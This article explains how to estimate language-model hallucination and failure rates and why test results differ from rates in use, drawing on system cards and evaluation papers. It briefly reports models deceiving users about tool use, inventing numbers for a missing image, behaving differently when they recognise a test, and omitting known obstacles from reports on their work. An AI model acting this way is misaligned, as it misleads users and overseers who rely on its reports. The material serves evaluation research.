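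The model itself can also change the production mix. A benchmark uses fixed prompts, whereas in deployment the model and its users together determine which prompts arise, as *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) explains. Suppose a new version errs on 25% of obscure questions instead of 30%, and customers respond by asking more of them, so the mix becomes 40/20/40. The overall error rate rises from 10.5% to 11.4%, even though the model has improved.

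### Where the gap comes from

The prompt mix is one of five main reasons why observed risk differs from latent risk.

| Source of the gap | What goes wrong | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt mix | The test has too many or too few prompts of some kinds | Reweighting, or sampling real prompts |
| Too few prompts | Chance distorts the rate, and rare failures may not appear | More representative prompts |
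| Too few runs per prompt | A prompt that fails only sometimes may look safe | Repeated runs |
| Grader error | The grader misses failures or flags good responses | Checking a sample by hand and correcting the rate |
| Behaviour that changes under test | The model responds differently when it recognises a test | More realistic tests |

These problems can occur together. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) say in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that OpenAI's usual pre-release tests may cover too few uses, contain unrepresentative prompts and be recognisable to the model as tests. Adding more prompts of the same kind would reduce the effect of chance but would not solve any of these problems.

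### What a test with no failures can establish

If a test produces no failures, the observed risk is zero, but the latent risk may not be. Let r be the latent risk, and suppose that the n test prompts are an independent random sample of production prompts, with one response to each. The chance that all n responses are free of failures is

(1 − r)ⁿ

The largest r that would still give a clean test 5% of the time satisfies (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − r) ≈ −3. When r is small, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so

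r ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, if none of n cases shows a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who reported a series of operations with no complications, and advised using it for series of more than 30 cases.

After 1,000 clean tests, the latent risk could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, a system that receives 10 million prompts a day would hallucinate 30,000 times a day. The true number might be far lower, or even zero. Lowering the upper bound to 10 a day would take 3 million clean tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) identifies this difference in scale between testing and deployment as a basic problem for evaluation, since failures too rare to appear in a test may still occur in use.

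The limit is higher if the test prompts are unrepresentative. Of 1,000 prompts in the 80/15/5 mix above, only 50 are obscure questions. Even if the model answers all 50 correctly, its error rate on such questions could be as high as 5.8%. Since obscure questions make up 30% of production prompts, errors on them alone could affect about 1.7% of all answers, or roughly 175,000 a day.

The rule also assumes that the developers run one test of a fixed size. A system with a latent risk of 0.3% has a 5% chance of passing a 1,000-prompt test. If the developers retest the system after each change but never improve it, they have a 40% chance of at least one pass in ten tests. They could then report that pass as evidence that the risk is below 0.3%.

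Li and colleagues' method puts an upper limit on the chance that the next response will contain a kind of failure not yet seen in testing, which is close to the problem that Turing's method addresses. Developers can check the results as often as they like and stop testing when the risk looks low enough. Li and colleagues tried the method on about 5,000 recorded sessions of AI coding agents, which contained 538 kinds of failure. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to establish that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. The failures included more than hallucinations, but the result shows how much testing even a modest guarantee can require.

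### Repeated runs and unreliable graders

Running the same prompts many times does not make up for having too few of them. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested three models on extracting official hazard codes from web pages about chemicals. They ran each model ten times on each of nine substances, for a total of 270 calls, and lost three to technical errors. All seven of Gemini 2.5 Flash's failures occurred on a single substance, so the runs were not independent. Tunctürk and colleagues say the remaining 267 runs were worth between 9 and 267 independent tests.

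GPT-5-mini, the best of the three models, made no errors, but the highest estimate of its failure probability depended heavily on what Tunctürk and colleagues counted as a test. It was 3.6% when they counted every run separately and 33.5% when they counted each substance once. Some of the other models' failures were missing codes, not invented ones, but the same reasoning applies to hallucination. Repeated runs are more useful for finding which prompts are risky, because a prompt that fails one time in ten will usually pass a single run.

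Grader errors matter most when hallucinations are rare. Suppose that a grader catches 90% of false answers and wrongly flags 2% of good ones. If the true error rate is 1%, the grader will report about 2.9%, most of it false alarms. If the true rate is 10.5%, the grader will report 11.2%, which is nearly right. With s for the share of failures caught and f for the share of good answers wrongly flagged, the correction is

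true rate = (reported rate − f)/(s − f)

The values of s and f must be appropriate for the responses being graded. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) warns that a grader's measured accuracy depends on how evaluators chose the responses they checked, and may not hold for other responses.

In Broadwater and Broadwater's study, for example, one author checked 200 responses by hand and agreed with the automatic grader on 80% of them. Their figures imply that the grader wrongly flagged 17 of the 104 responses the author considered acceptable, or about 16%. But in the main test it flagged only 7.5% of one model's responses, so its false-alarm rate there must have been much lower. Putting 16% into the formula above would give a negative failure rate.

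Evaluators can reduce the work of hand-checking by combining an automatic grader with occasional human checks. In Li and colleagues' experiment, this cut the average number of human labels from 3,045 to 896, but the test needed 8,943 sessions instead of 3,045 to allow for the grader's mistakes.

### The operational profile

Software engineers faced the same problem long before language models. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, describe a program's operational profile, which lists its inputs and how often each occurs in use. Musa (1996), in *The Operational Profile*, dates the concept to a 1987 book he co-wrote. The profile was meant to make tests realistic, so that measured reliability would reflect real use.

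Musa and Ackerman tell testers to choose test cases in proportion to the operational profile, record how long the program runs between failures, and keep testing until they can show, at a chosen confidence level, that the failure rate is low enough. The result describes the program under that pattern of use. If two customers use different features of the same program, one may encounter a fault every day and the other never.

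Counting faults is therefore a poor way to measure reliability. Zhao cites a study of nine IBM products in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 of these faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, a tenth as many as fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years. Similarly, a long list of prompts that make a model hallucinate is a poor measure of its error rate unless we know how often people send them.

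Musa and Ackerman also describe a Hewlett-Packard test in which the software in a new computer terminal failed at about 48,000 times the rate that customers later experienced. The engineers had used the software much harder than customers would and deliberately tried to make it fail. When the company applied this ratio to tests of a second terminal, it predicted a failure rate of 1.41% a year, and the observed rate was 1.58%. An unrepresentative test can therefore support a good forecast if its relationship to real use is known and stable. That is more likely for two similar terminals than for a chatbot whose users keep finding new things to ask.

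Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, apply the concept to language models. They define reliability as the probability of completing a given number of future tasks without a failure, under a given operational profile. With a latent risk of r and N independent tasks, this is (1 − r)ᴺ, the same calculation as for the steps of a long task. For ten questions to the customer-service model, the results are:

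| Questions asked | Chance of ten answers without an error |
|---|---|
| Common only | 90% |
| Test mix | 73% |
| Production mix | 33% |
| Obscure only | 3% |

Two customers can therefore have very different experiences of the same model, and both can be right about how reliable it is for them.

A company may not know its operational profile exactly, especially before release. Tunctürk and colleagues recommend using a range for each share instead of a single figure, and calculating the result as a range too. If policy questions make up 20% of prompts and obscure questions make up between 20% and 40%, the customer-service model's latent risk is between 7.6% and 13.4%. This range does not include uncertainty in the error rates.

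### Is latent risk a useful concept?

Latent risk seems similar to generalisation error, which is a trained model's error rate on new data. Gumaan describes hallucinations as instances of generalisation error and gives standard bounds, in which the true error rate is at most the measured rate plus a term that shrinks as the sample grows.

The objection is partly right, because latent risk is an expected error rate, a familiar quantity in statistics. If the test prompts are a random sample of production prompts and the grader is accurate, observed and latent risk differ only by sampling error. But the standard bounds require the sample and the new data to come from the same distribution. In the customer-service example they don't, and even a billion test prompts in the 80/15/5 mix would still give an error rate of 3.05%. Gumaan also notes that hallucination in modern models is often a problem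 of distribution shift or incomplete knowledge, not of generalisation in the usual statistical sense. The term "latent risk" is useful because it makes clear that the prompts that matter are those the system will receive in use.

A company can check a claim about failures that no test has shown by grading a random sample of the system's responses once it is in use. If the true error rate is 10.5%, a sample of 2,000 will usually give a figure within 1.3 percentage points of it, which is easily enough to show that a forecast of 3.05% was wrong.

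Williams and colleagues ran this kind of check at OpenAI. They estimated how often a model would misbehave in use, then applied the same automatic graders to real conversations after its release and compared the rates. They measured prohibited content and behaviour such as deceiving users about tool use, not factual errors in general. The procedure would also work for hallucination if the graders could recognise false claims, which often requires an outside source.

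No sample can prove that the latent risk is exactly zero, and each result applies only to the version and period sampled. The company will need a new sample if it changes the model, the model's instructions or the documents the model can search, or if customers start asking different questions.

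## How far do error rates on test prompts differ from error rates in use?

Published hallucination rates for gpt-5-thinking, which OpenAI released in August 2025, range from 1.1% to 40%. The tests used different prompts and counted different things, and only some let the model search the web. Some tests overstate the risk in use and others understate it.

### Tests built from earlier failures

Developers publish many of these rates in system cards, which describe how they tested a model before release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of the new model on old ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. OpenAI measured how often the model's new response contained any error and how often it repeated the flagged error. The company expects these error rates to be much higher than those in ordinary use and warns readers not to treat them as production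 rates.

Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, especially when it had little time to reason. In July, OpenAI had reported that Sol made only slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 on flagged conversations.

A test built from one model's failures can also exaggerate progress. Suppose that models A and B each fail on 5 of the same 100 prompts, with only one failure in common. On a test made up of A's failures, A would fail all 5 prompts and B only one, although the two are equally reliable on the full 100. OpenAI's flagged conversations come from users of its earlier models, so they may be biased against those models in the same way.

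The size of an improvement also depends on the prompts. For OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update to that model's system card, the company used three sets of difficult prompts:

- conversations that depend heavily on facts
- conversations flagged by users
- hard medical, legal and financial questions

GPT-5.6 Luna, the smaller of the two models tested, made over 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on the medical, legal and financial questions, but only about 30% fewer on the other two sets. GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer on all three sets. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), mentions only the medical, legal and financial questions, where responses with at least one error were 62% less common with Luna and 68% less common with Sol. A customer who read only the announcement would think the two models had improved by similar amounts.

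Two of OpenAI's comparisons between tests and real use concern other kinds of failure. The first is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that gpt-5-main scored 64% lower for sycophancy than GPT-4o on fixed test prompts. In early trials with real users, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users, so the test gave a good estimate of the improvement.

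In simulated conversations about self-harm, 9.9% of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages broke OpenAI's rules, compared with 3.3% of its predecessor's. But OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses in its experiments with real users. The simulated users were deliberately adversarial, which may explain the difference.

### How much do hard prompts overstate the risk?

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which introduced GPT-5.2, gives figures for deception in real traffic and on hard prompts. OpenAI defines deception as a response that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. This overlaps with hallucination because it includes fabricated facts and citations, but it also includes false claims about using tools or doing work in the background. For the real-traffic figures, OpenAI ran automatic monitors over large samples of conversations from pre-release user trials.

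| Where OpenAI measured deception | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Prompts like those that had elicited deception before | 11.8% | 5.4% |
| Questions that need web search, with the search tool broken | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Coding tasks designed to be impossible | 17.6% | 25.6% |
| Questions about a missing image | 34.1% | 54% |
| The same, with a strict answer format | 34.3% | 88.8% |

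The test error rate in the second row is 1.5 times the rate in real traffic for GPT-5.1 and 3.4 times for GPT-5.2. Hewlett-Packard's forecast worked because this ratio was stable across terminals, but here it more than doubled between consecutive versions of a model. Applying GPT-5.1's ratio to GPT-5.2's test result would have predicted a rate of 3.5% in real traffic, over twice the actual rate.

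The table also shows that an average over real traffic can understate the risk for a particular user. Some of the missing-image prompts demanded a fixed format, such as "Only output an integer", and GPT-5.2 usually made up a number instead of pointing out that there was no image. Software that reads invoices might use this kind of prompt. If it processes 100,000 invoices a day and 1% of the images fail to upload, a model that behaved as GPT-5.2 did in the test would invent about 890 figures a day. The company could avoid most of them by checking for the image first, but the 1.6% average would give it no reason to.

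A newer model is not always more honest in every respect. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi reports that OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

### Rates on ordinary conversations

For GPT-5, OpenAI also measured factual errors on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. A language model with web access acted as grader. It extracted the factual claims from each response and looked for major and minor errors. OpenAI published these results, all with web search on:

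| Model | Claims with any error | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

By this measure, o3's claims were wrong 2.8 times as often as gpt-5-thinking's. On two public sets of prompts that ask for long factual answers, OpenAI found a ratio of more than 5. On SimpleQA, without web access, o3 was wrong on 46% of questions and gpt-5-thinking on 40%, a ratio of 1.15. The newer model did better in all three comparisons, but the size of its advantage varied widely.

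To check the grader, OpenAI had people judge the extracted claims independently, and they agreed with the grader about 75% of the time. OpenAI's staff reviewed the disagreements and found that the grader tended to correctly flag errors the people had missed. That is somewhat reassuring, but 25% disagreement is large when the error rate being measured is 4.5%. If the grader wrongly flagged even 2% of correct claims, nearly half of the errors it reported for gpt-5-thinking would be false alarms.

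OpenAI used a similar method for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Aigazine gives the results, again for prompts meant to resemble real conversations:

| Model | Claims with an error | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

GPT-5 Thinking is in both tables, and between August and December its error rate per claim fell from 4.5% to 1.1% while its error rate per response rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. A change in the prompts or the grading is a more likely cause than a change in the model, because a better model would normally improve on both measures. For example, the grader may have split responses into more claims or stopped counting some minor errors. The model may also have changed a little, since OpenAI says that it compares new models with the latest versions of old ones. The December table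 can be used to compare its three models, but combining it with the August table would give a false picture of progress.

The 2026 cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra report results on harder prompts instead. The August set of fact-heavy conversations, which OpenAI drew from real traffic, is the closest of these to ordinary use. It leaves out the many conversations with little to get wrong, such as requests to rewrite an email, so its error rate should be higher than ChatGPT's overall average. OpenAI says that results on this set do not reflect how common errors are in production.

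### Why 0.8% of claims can mean 5.8% of responses

A response usually contains several claims, and one bad claim is enough to spoil it. The chance of at least one error grows with the number of claims, just as it grows with the number of steps in a long task. If each claim has a 0.8% chance of being wrong, and errors are independent, the same formula gives:

| Claims in the response | Chance of at least one error |
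|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% |
| 7 | 5.5% |
| 20 | 15% |
| 50 | 33% |

GPT-5.2's two rates are therefore consistent with responses of about seven claims. Even if errors aren't independent, the average response must contain at least 7.25 claims for 5.8% of responses to have an error. This is because the share of responses with an error can't exceed the average number of errors per response, which is 0.8% of the average number of claims. If errors cluster, as Chakrabarti found in long responses, the average number of claims must be higher.

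The August figures for gpt-5-thinking look very different because the two columns count different errors. Responses averaged 7.2 correct claims, and 4.5% of all claims were wrong, which works out to about one error for every three responses. Only 4.8% of responses had a major error, so most of the errors must have been minor, or several must have fallen in the same response.

The rate that matters depends on how people use the answers. Someone who looks up a single date in a long response needs the rate per claim. A company that sends whole responses to customers without checking them needs the rate per response. At 5.8%, 58,000 of every million responses it sends would contain a major error.

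### How web search changes the rate

A model that can search the web doesn't have to rely on what it learned in training. stephenvantran (2025), in *GPT‑5.2*, repeats a second set of rates from Mashable's coverage of the same system card. These are higher than Aigazine's and appear to be the rates per response with web search off. If so, the effect of search is:

| Model | Search off | Search on | Reduction |
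|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 16.8% | 7.3% | 57% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 12.7% | 8.8% | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 10.9% | 5.8% | 47% |

Search helped all three models, but not equally. GPT-5.1 did better than GPT-5 without search and worse with it. A company choosing between the two would need to know whether its system will have search.

ChatGPT has search on by default, but OpenAI notes in the GPT-5 system card that many requests from other companies' software do not use it. A company that used GPT-5.2 without search in its product but relied on the 5.8% error rate measured with search would underestimate the product's error rate by almost half, even if its customers asked the same questions as ChatGPT's users.

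With search on, fewer than 1% of GPT-5.2's claims were wrong in each of five areas, including law, finance and current events. *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark of harder questions, reports much higher rates. Its 950 starting questions cover legal cases, medical guidelines, research and programming, and each is extended into a three-turn conversation. The model has to cite sources for its factual claims, and the grader checks whether each source exists and supports the claim. Claude Opus 4.5 had a hallucination rate of about 60% without web search and about 30% with it.

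Part of the difference comes from what *HalluHard* counts as a failure. It counts invented sources, and also real sources that do not support the claim they are cited for, even if the claim is true. Search is good at preventing invented sources, because the model can cite a page it has just found. It is less effective against unsupported claims, which remained common with search on, because the model can still misread the page or attribute too much to it. Unsupported claims are also harder for users to catch, because the link works and they have to open the source and compare it with the claim.

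Claude Opus 4.5 dates from November 2025, and Anthropic has since released stronger models, so the current rate may differ from 30%. The result is still a warning that a model with a rate below 1% on typical questions can have a very high rate on specialised ones.

Error rates also depend on how much a model reasons. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra reports each model's best score at any level of reasoning effort. Most people use ChatGPT at its lowest settings, which is why OpenAI ran the safety tests for its August update at those settings. A user who wants a quick answer may therefore get a less reliable one than the model gave in the launch tests.

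### What is the rate a percentage of?

Suppose a model answers some questions correctly, gets some wrong and abstains on the rest. There are at least three ways to calculate its hallucination rate:

- wrong answers ÷ all questions
- wrong answers ÷ questions it attempted
- wrong answers ÷ questions it did not get right

Results on the same test can differ widely between models. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking got 55% of questions right and 40% wrong, and abstained on about 5%. The smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%.

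| Wrong answers as a share of | gpt-5-thinking | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 40% | 26% |
| Questions attempted | 42% | 54% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 89% | 33% |

The smaller model looks better in the first and third rows and worse in the second, although all six figures come from the same responses. The first row shows how many false answers users will see if they ask questions like these. The second shows how likely an answer is to be wrong once the model has given one. The third shows how often the model guesses when it lacks the answer.

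Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares models, uses the third definition in AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of 6,000 difficult factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that are not fully correct, including abstentions. Readers often mistake it for the share of questions that a model gets wrong. To convert it, multiply by the share of questions that the model did not answer correctly:

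errors per question = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, the model had an accuracy of about 53% and a hallucination rate of 88%. The hallucination rate covers only the 47% of test questions that the model did not answer correctly, so it gave wrong answers to 0.88 × 0.47, or about 41%, of all the questions. That rate is high, but it is less than half the published 88%, and the questions were chosen for their difficulty.

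The AA-Omniscience rate can rise when a model makes fewer errors. Suppose an old model gets 50% of questions right and 25% wrong, and abstains on 25%. Its hallucination rate is 50%. A new version gets 80% right and 15% wrong, and abstains on 5%. Its hallucination rate is 75%, although it gives 40% fewer false answers. The higher rate correctly reflects that the new version guesses more often when it lacks the answer, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know how many false answers to expect.

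### Comparing two published rates

The launch of GPT-6 Astra shows that a percentage given alone can tell readers little. OpenAI's announcement reported that Astra scored 4.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 12.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark". Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page. Within about three hours of the first copy, the figures had changed to 2% and 9.4%. By the next day, the original figures were back.

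OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluation results vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, the software around it and the run. When the rate is 4.2%, a difference of a few points can halve or double it.

The benchmark may have measured only false claims that a model makes about its own abilities. OpenAI listed it under alignment, and the same announcement describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation" in which Astra was a third as likely as Sol to make such claims. The ratio of 12.2% to 4.2% is 2.9, so this is probably the same test. If so, the 4.2% is the rate of errors such as promising to send a reminder with no means of sending one, and it does not measure how often Astra gets a drug dose or a court case wrong.

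Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card has barely any details about the benchmark and does not give the number of test items. With 500 items, a result of 4.2% would have a margin of error of about 1.8 percentage points. With 5,000, the margin would be about 0.6 points, and a drop to 2% could hardly be due to chance.

Before comparing two rates, a reader needs to know which prompts each test used, which tools the model had, what the percentage is a share of, and who or what graded the responses. Suppose one supplier advertises a hallucination rate of 2% and another 10%. If the first rate is the share of claims that are false, and the second is the share of five-claim responses with at least one false claim, the two systems could be equally accurate, since 1 − 0.98⁵ is about 10%. If the first supplier also tested with search on and the buyer will use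 the system with search off, the first system could be the worse choice.

The safest comparison is between models that one evaluator tested at the same time, on the same prompts, with the same tools and grader. Even then, the grader may favour one of them. A grader that checks only whether claims are true will miss the unsupported citations that *HalluHard* counts, so a model that cites carelessly will look better than it should. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that he would like companies to explain what changed in a test whenever they revise a published score.

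## Why can a model pass its tests and still fail in use?

Because a model's responses vary from run to run, it can give a false answer to a prompt that it has already answered correctly. If the per-prompt failure probability is p and the runs are independent, the chance of N runs without a failure is

(1 − p)ᴺ

For p = 2%, the chance is 90% for five runs and 5% for 150.

| Per-prompt failure probability | Chance of 5 clean runs | Chance of 150 clean runs |
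|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | Almost 0 |
| 2% | 90% | 5% |
| 0.2% | 99% | 74% |
| 0.02% | 99.9% | 97% |

A hidden failure is one that does not appear in a prompt's first few runs but does appear in later ones. If a prompt produces a false answer 0.2% of the time and customers send it 10,000 times a day, they will get about 20 false answers a day. Yet the prompt would pass a test of 150 runs about three times out of four.

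A hallucination can stay hidden only if the model usually gets the answer right. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, so one run was enough to expose the problem.

### Five runs against 150

Broadwater and Broadwater measured how much a short test misses. They took 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a benchmark of risky requests based on regulations and company policies, and ran each one five times on two small open models. They then ran each prompt another 150 times in a separate test. The failures they counted were unsafe responses, such as harmful instructions, not factual errors.

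| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses, 5 runs per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe responses, 150 runs per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts that failed at least once in 5 runs | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts that failed at least once in 150 runs | 1,554 | 290 |
| Prompts with no failure in 5 runs | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Of these, prompts that failed in the 150 runs | 790 (16.0%) | 214 (3.8%) |

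The overall failure rate barely moved, but the number of prompts seen to fail doubled for Qwen and more than tripled for Gemma.

This is possible because the overall rate pools all the responses. Five runs of 5,694 prompts give 28,470 responses, which is plenty for estimating an average, but only five of them are for any one prompt. Suppose that 1,000 prompts each have a 2% chance of failure. Five runs of each will produce about 100 failures in 5,000 responses, which is the correct rate of 2%. But those failures will fall on only about 96 prompts, and the other 904 will show no failures. After 150 runs the rate will still be 2%, but about 950 of the prompts will have failed at least once.

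A short test can therefore tell a company how many failures to expect on prompts like these, but not which prompts to fix or block. The two aims also call for different tests. With M prompts and N runs of each, the variance of the estimated failure rate is

V/M + W/(MN)

where V is the variance of p between prompts and W is the average of p(1 − p). For a fixed total number of runs, MN, the second term doesn't change, and the first is smallest when every run uses a new prompt.

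Suppose a model fails half the time on 10% of prompts and never fails on the rest, so its true failure rate is 5%. A company has the budget for 10,000 runs. If it runs 10,000 prompts once each, the margin of error is about 0.4 percentage points, but the model will pass on about half of the 1,000 risky prompts, and the test will miss them. If it runs 100 prompts 100 times each, it will identify all of the risky prompts in the sample, but there will be only about ten, and the margin of error on the overall rate will be about 3 points.

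In an earlier paper, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) argues that shallow tests substantially underestimate the risk in operation. The later results support a narrower claim, since five runs per prompt underestimated the number of prompts that can fail but not the overall failure rate.

The earlier paper also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. With 100 runs per prompt, the rate of unsafe responses was about 5.5% at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1, so most of the failures remained even at the lowest setting. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, so if the most probable response is a failure, the user will tend to get it every time. The same should apply to factual errors. A model that gives the wrong birthday in 30% of runs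 may always give the right one at temperature 0, but if it gives one particular wrong date in 70% of runs, it may always give that date.

### Which of the clean prompts need more testing?

Running all 4,923 of Qwen's apparently safe prompts 150 times takes over 738,000 runs. Broadwater and Broadwater looked for a way to choose the prompts most likely to repay the effort:

1. Run every prompt five times and label each response as a failure or not.
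2. Describe each prompt with 1,024 numbers that represent its meaning, so that similar prompts have similar numbers, and 35 simple features of the text, such as its length and readability.
3. Train a classifier on these descriptions to predict whether a response will be a failure.
4. Score each prompt with a version of the classifier that has not seen it or any other prompt with the same intent.
5. Rank the prompts that had no failures and run the top 10% many more times.

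The classifier never used the results of the 150 runs. Of the 493 Qwen prompts with the highest scores, 201 (40.8%) had hidden failures, which is 2.54 times the 16.0% expected from choosing at random. For Gemma, 40 of the top 561 had hidden failures, 1.87 times the rate expected at random. Not counting the first test, finding one Qwen prompt with hidden failures took about 370 runs with the ranking and would take about 935 without it.

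A much simpler method did nearly as well. It ranks each prompt by its average similarity to the five most similar prompts that failed in the first test. Its gains were 2.40 times for Qwen and 1.68 times for Gemma. The 95% interval around the classifier's 2.54 is 2.30 to 2.81, which includes 2.40, so the classifier may have no real advantage. Ranking prompts by length alone did worse than chance for Qwen.

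The ranking still left 589 of Qwen's 790 hidden failures outside the top 10%, so a low score does not show that a prompt is safe. Broadwater and Broadwater also tried the method on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of 313 harmful requests. When they added a safety instruction, only two prompts had hidden failures by the main definition. The method found one of them, a gain of nearly five times, but two failures are far too few to make that figure reliable.

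The automatic grader is a bigger worry because it agreed with a human 80% of the time. A single false alarm in 150 runs is enough to make a safe prompt look like a hidden failure. If the grader wrongly flagged 0.1% of good responses at random, about 14% of safe prompts would get at least one flag. Qwen's 16% could therefore include many false alarms. The ranking's success suggests that the flags are not purely random, but a grader that consistently misread certain topics would also produce a predictable pattern. Having people check the flagged responses on these prompts would help settle the question.

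The arithmetic of repeated runs applies equally to hallucination, but ranking may help less. Two requests for help with the same crime are likely to test the same weakness in a model's safety training, whereas two people's birthdays are unrelated facts, so an error on one is little evidence of an error on the other. Similarity might help more with broader gaps in knowledge, such as a product line the model learned very little about.

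### Do factual answers vary between runs?

Small models vary a great deal in their factual answers. For *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations*, Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2026) asked ten open models 200 questions about events in 2020 and 2022, such as who won a tennis title or a Nobel Prize. They collected 150 responses to each question from each model and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to label all 300,000. In slides, Onofri (2026) calls the dataset SOCRATES-300K and the analysis method APORIA.

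The same model often gave both correct and false responses to the same question. Ricco and colleagues analysed only the prompts with at least five of each, which excluded 22.3% of prompts on average. On the rest, 80.9% of responses were hallucinations, with rates ranging from 66.4% for Phi-4 to 87.6% for Mistral-7B.

Ricco and colleagues conclude that the models have the necessary knowledge but often fail to retrieve it. That may be true, but five correct responses out of 150 is weak evidence of knowledge. A model that picked at random from five leading tennis players, including the champion, would name the champion 20% of the time.

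The 80.9% is not a guide to the error rate of a commercial chatbot. The researchers tested models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using versions without instruction training. The prompt asked for extensive answers with added details, and under the grader's instructions, any response containing a false claim was a hallucination, so a model could name the right winner and still fail. Some questions had no right winner because neither Wimbledon nor the Eurovision Song Contest took place in 2020.

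These failure rates are also too high to leave many failures hidden. A prompt that fails 80.9% of the time would pass five runs in a row only about once in 4,000 attempts. Hidden failures would occur on prompts that a model nearly always answers correctly, but the analysis excluded every prompt with fewer than five false responses. Other researchers could use the published dataset, which has all 300,000 labelled responses, to repeat Broadwater and Broadwater's experiment on factual errors. They would face the same grading problem, because Claude's labels matched human judgement on only 87.9% of a sample of 1,000.

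Ricco and colleagues also looked for a way to label repeated responses with less effort. Correct responses to a prompt tended to resemble each other more than false ones did. After training on labelled responses to a prompt, their method classified the remaining responses to that prompt with 87.2% accuracy, and it came close to its best performance with 30 to 50 labels. But labelling every response a hallucination would have been about 80.9% accurate, and for Mistral-7B it would have been slightly more accurate than their method.

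Larger and newer models are more consistent, but still not completely consistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. When the test required consistent success across repeated runs and variants, the average fell to 85.8%. The model with the widest gap solved nearly every family at least once but only 18.6% consistently.

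Much of that fall is expected. A model with a 97% chance of success on each independent try will succeed four times in a row only 89% of the time. The stricter score is more relevant to a company that needs the same task to work every time, but it doesn't mean that the model is any worse on a single try.

The prompts are not typical of ordinary use. When Kelly and colleagues wrote the original prompt for each family, they ran it four times on each of five models and kept it only if at least one of the 20 runs failed. This makes the test harder than a random selection of easy questions, and it also excludes any prompt whose failures were too rare to appear in those runs. About 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. A confident miscount is a false statement presented as fact, but it is weak evidence of how often the same model will invent a court case.

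### Forecasting failures from a small test

If a test of 1,000 prompts shows no failures, the rule of three gives only an upper limit on the failure rate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, by Erik Jones and colleagues, describes a way to forecast what will happen with many more prompts. It uses each prompt's probability of failure, which Jones and colleagues call the elicitation probability. Two prompts with failure probabilities of 1 in a million and 1 in 100 may both pass a single run, but the second is a warning that failures may appear when many more prompts are run.

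The method concentrates on the riskiest prompts in the test:

1. Estimate p for every test prompt.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to find the score that only one prompt in n should exceed, which is −(ln n + b)/a.
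5. Convert that score back into a probability, using p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which the upper tail forms a straight line on this scale. The double logarithm also ensures no forecast probability exceeds 1.

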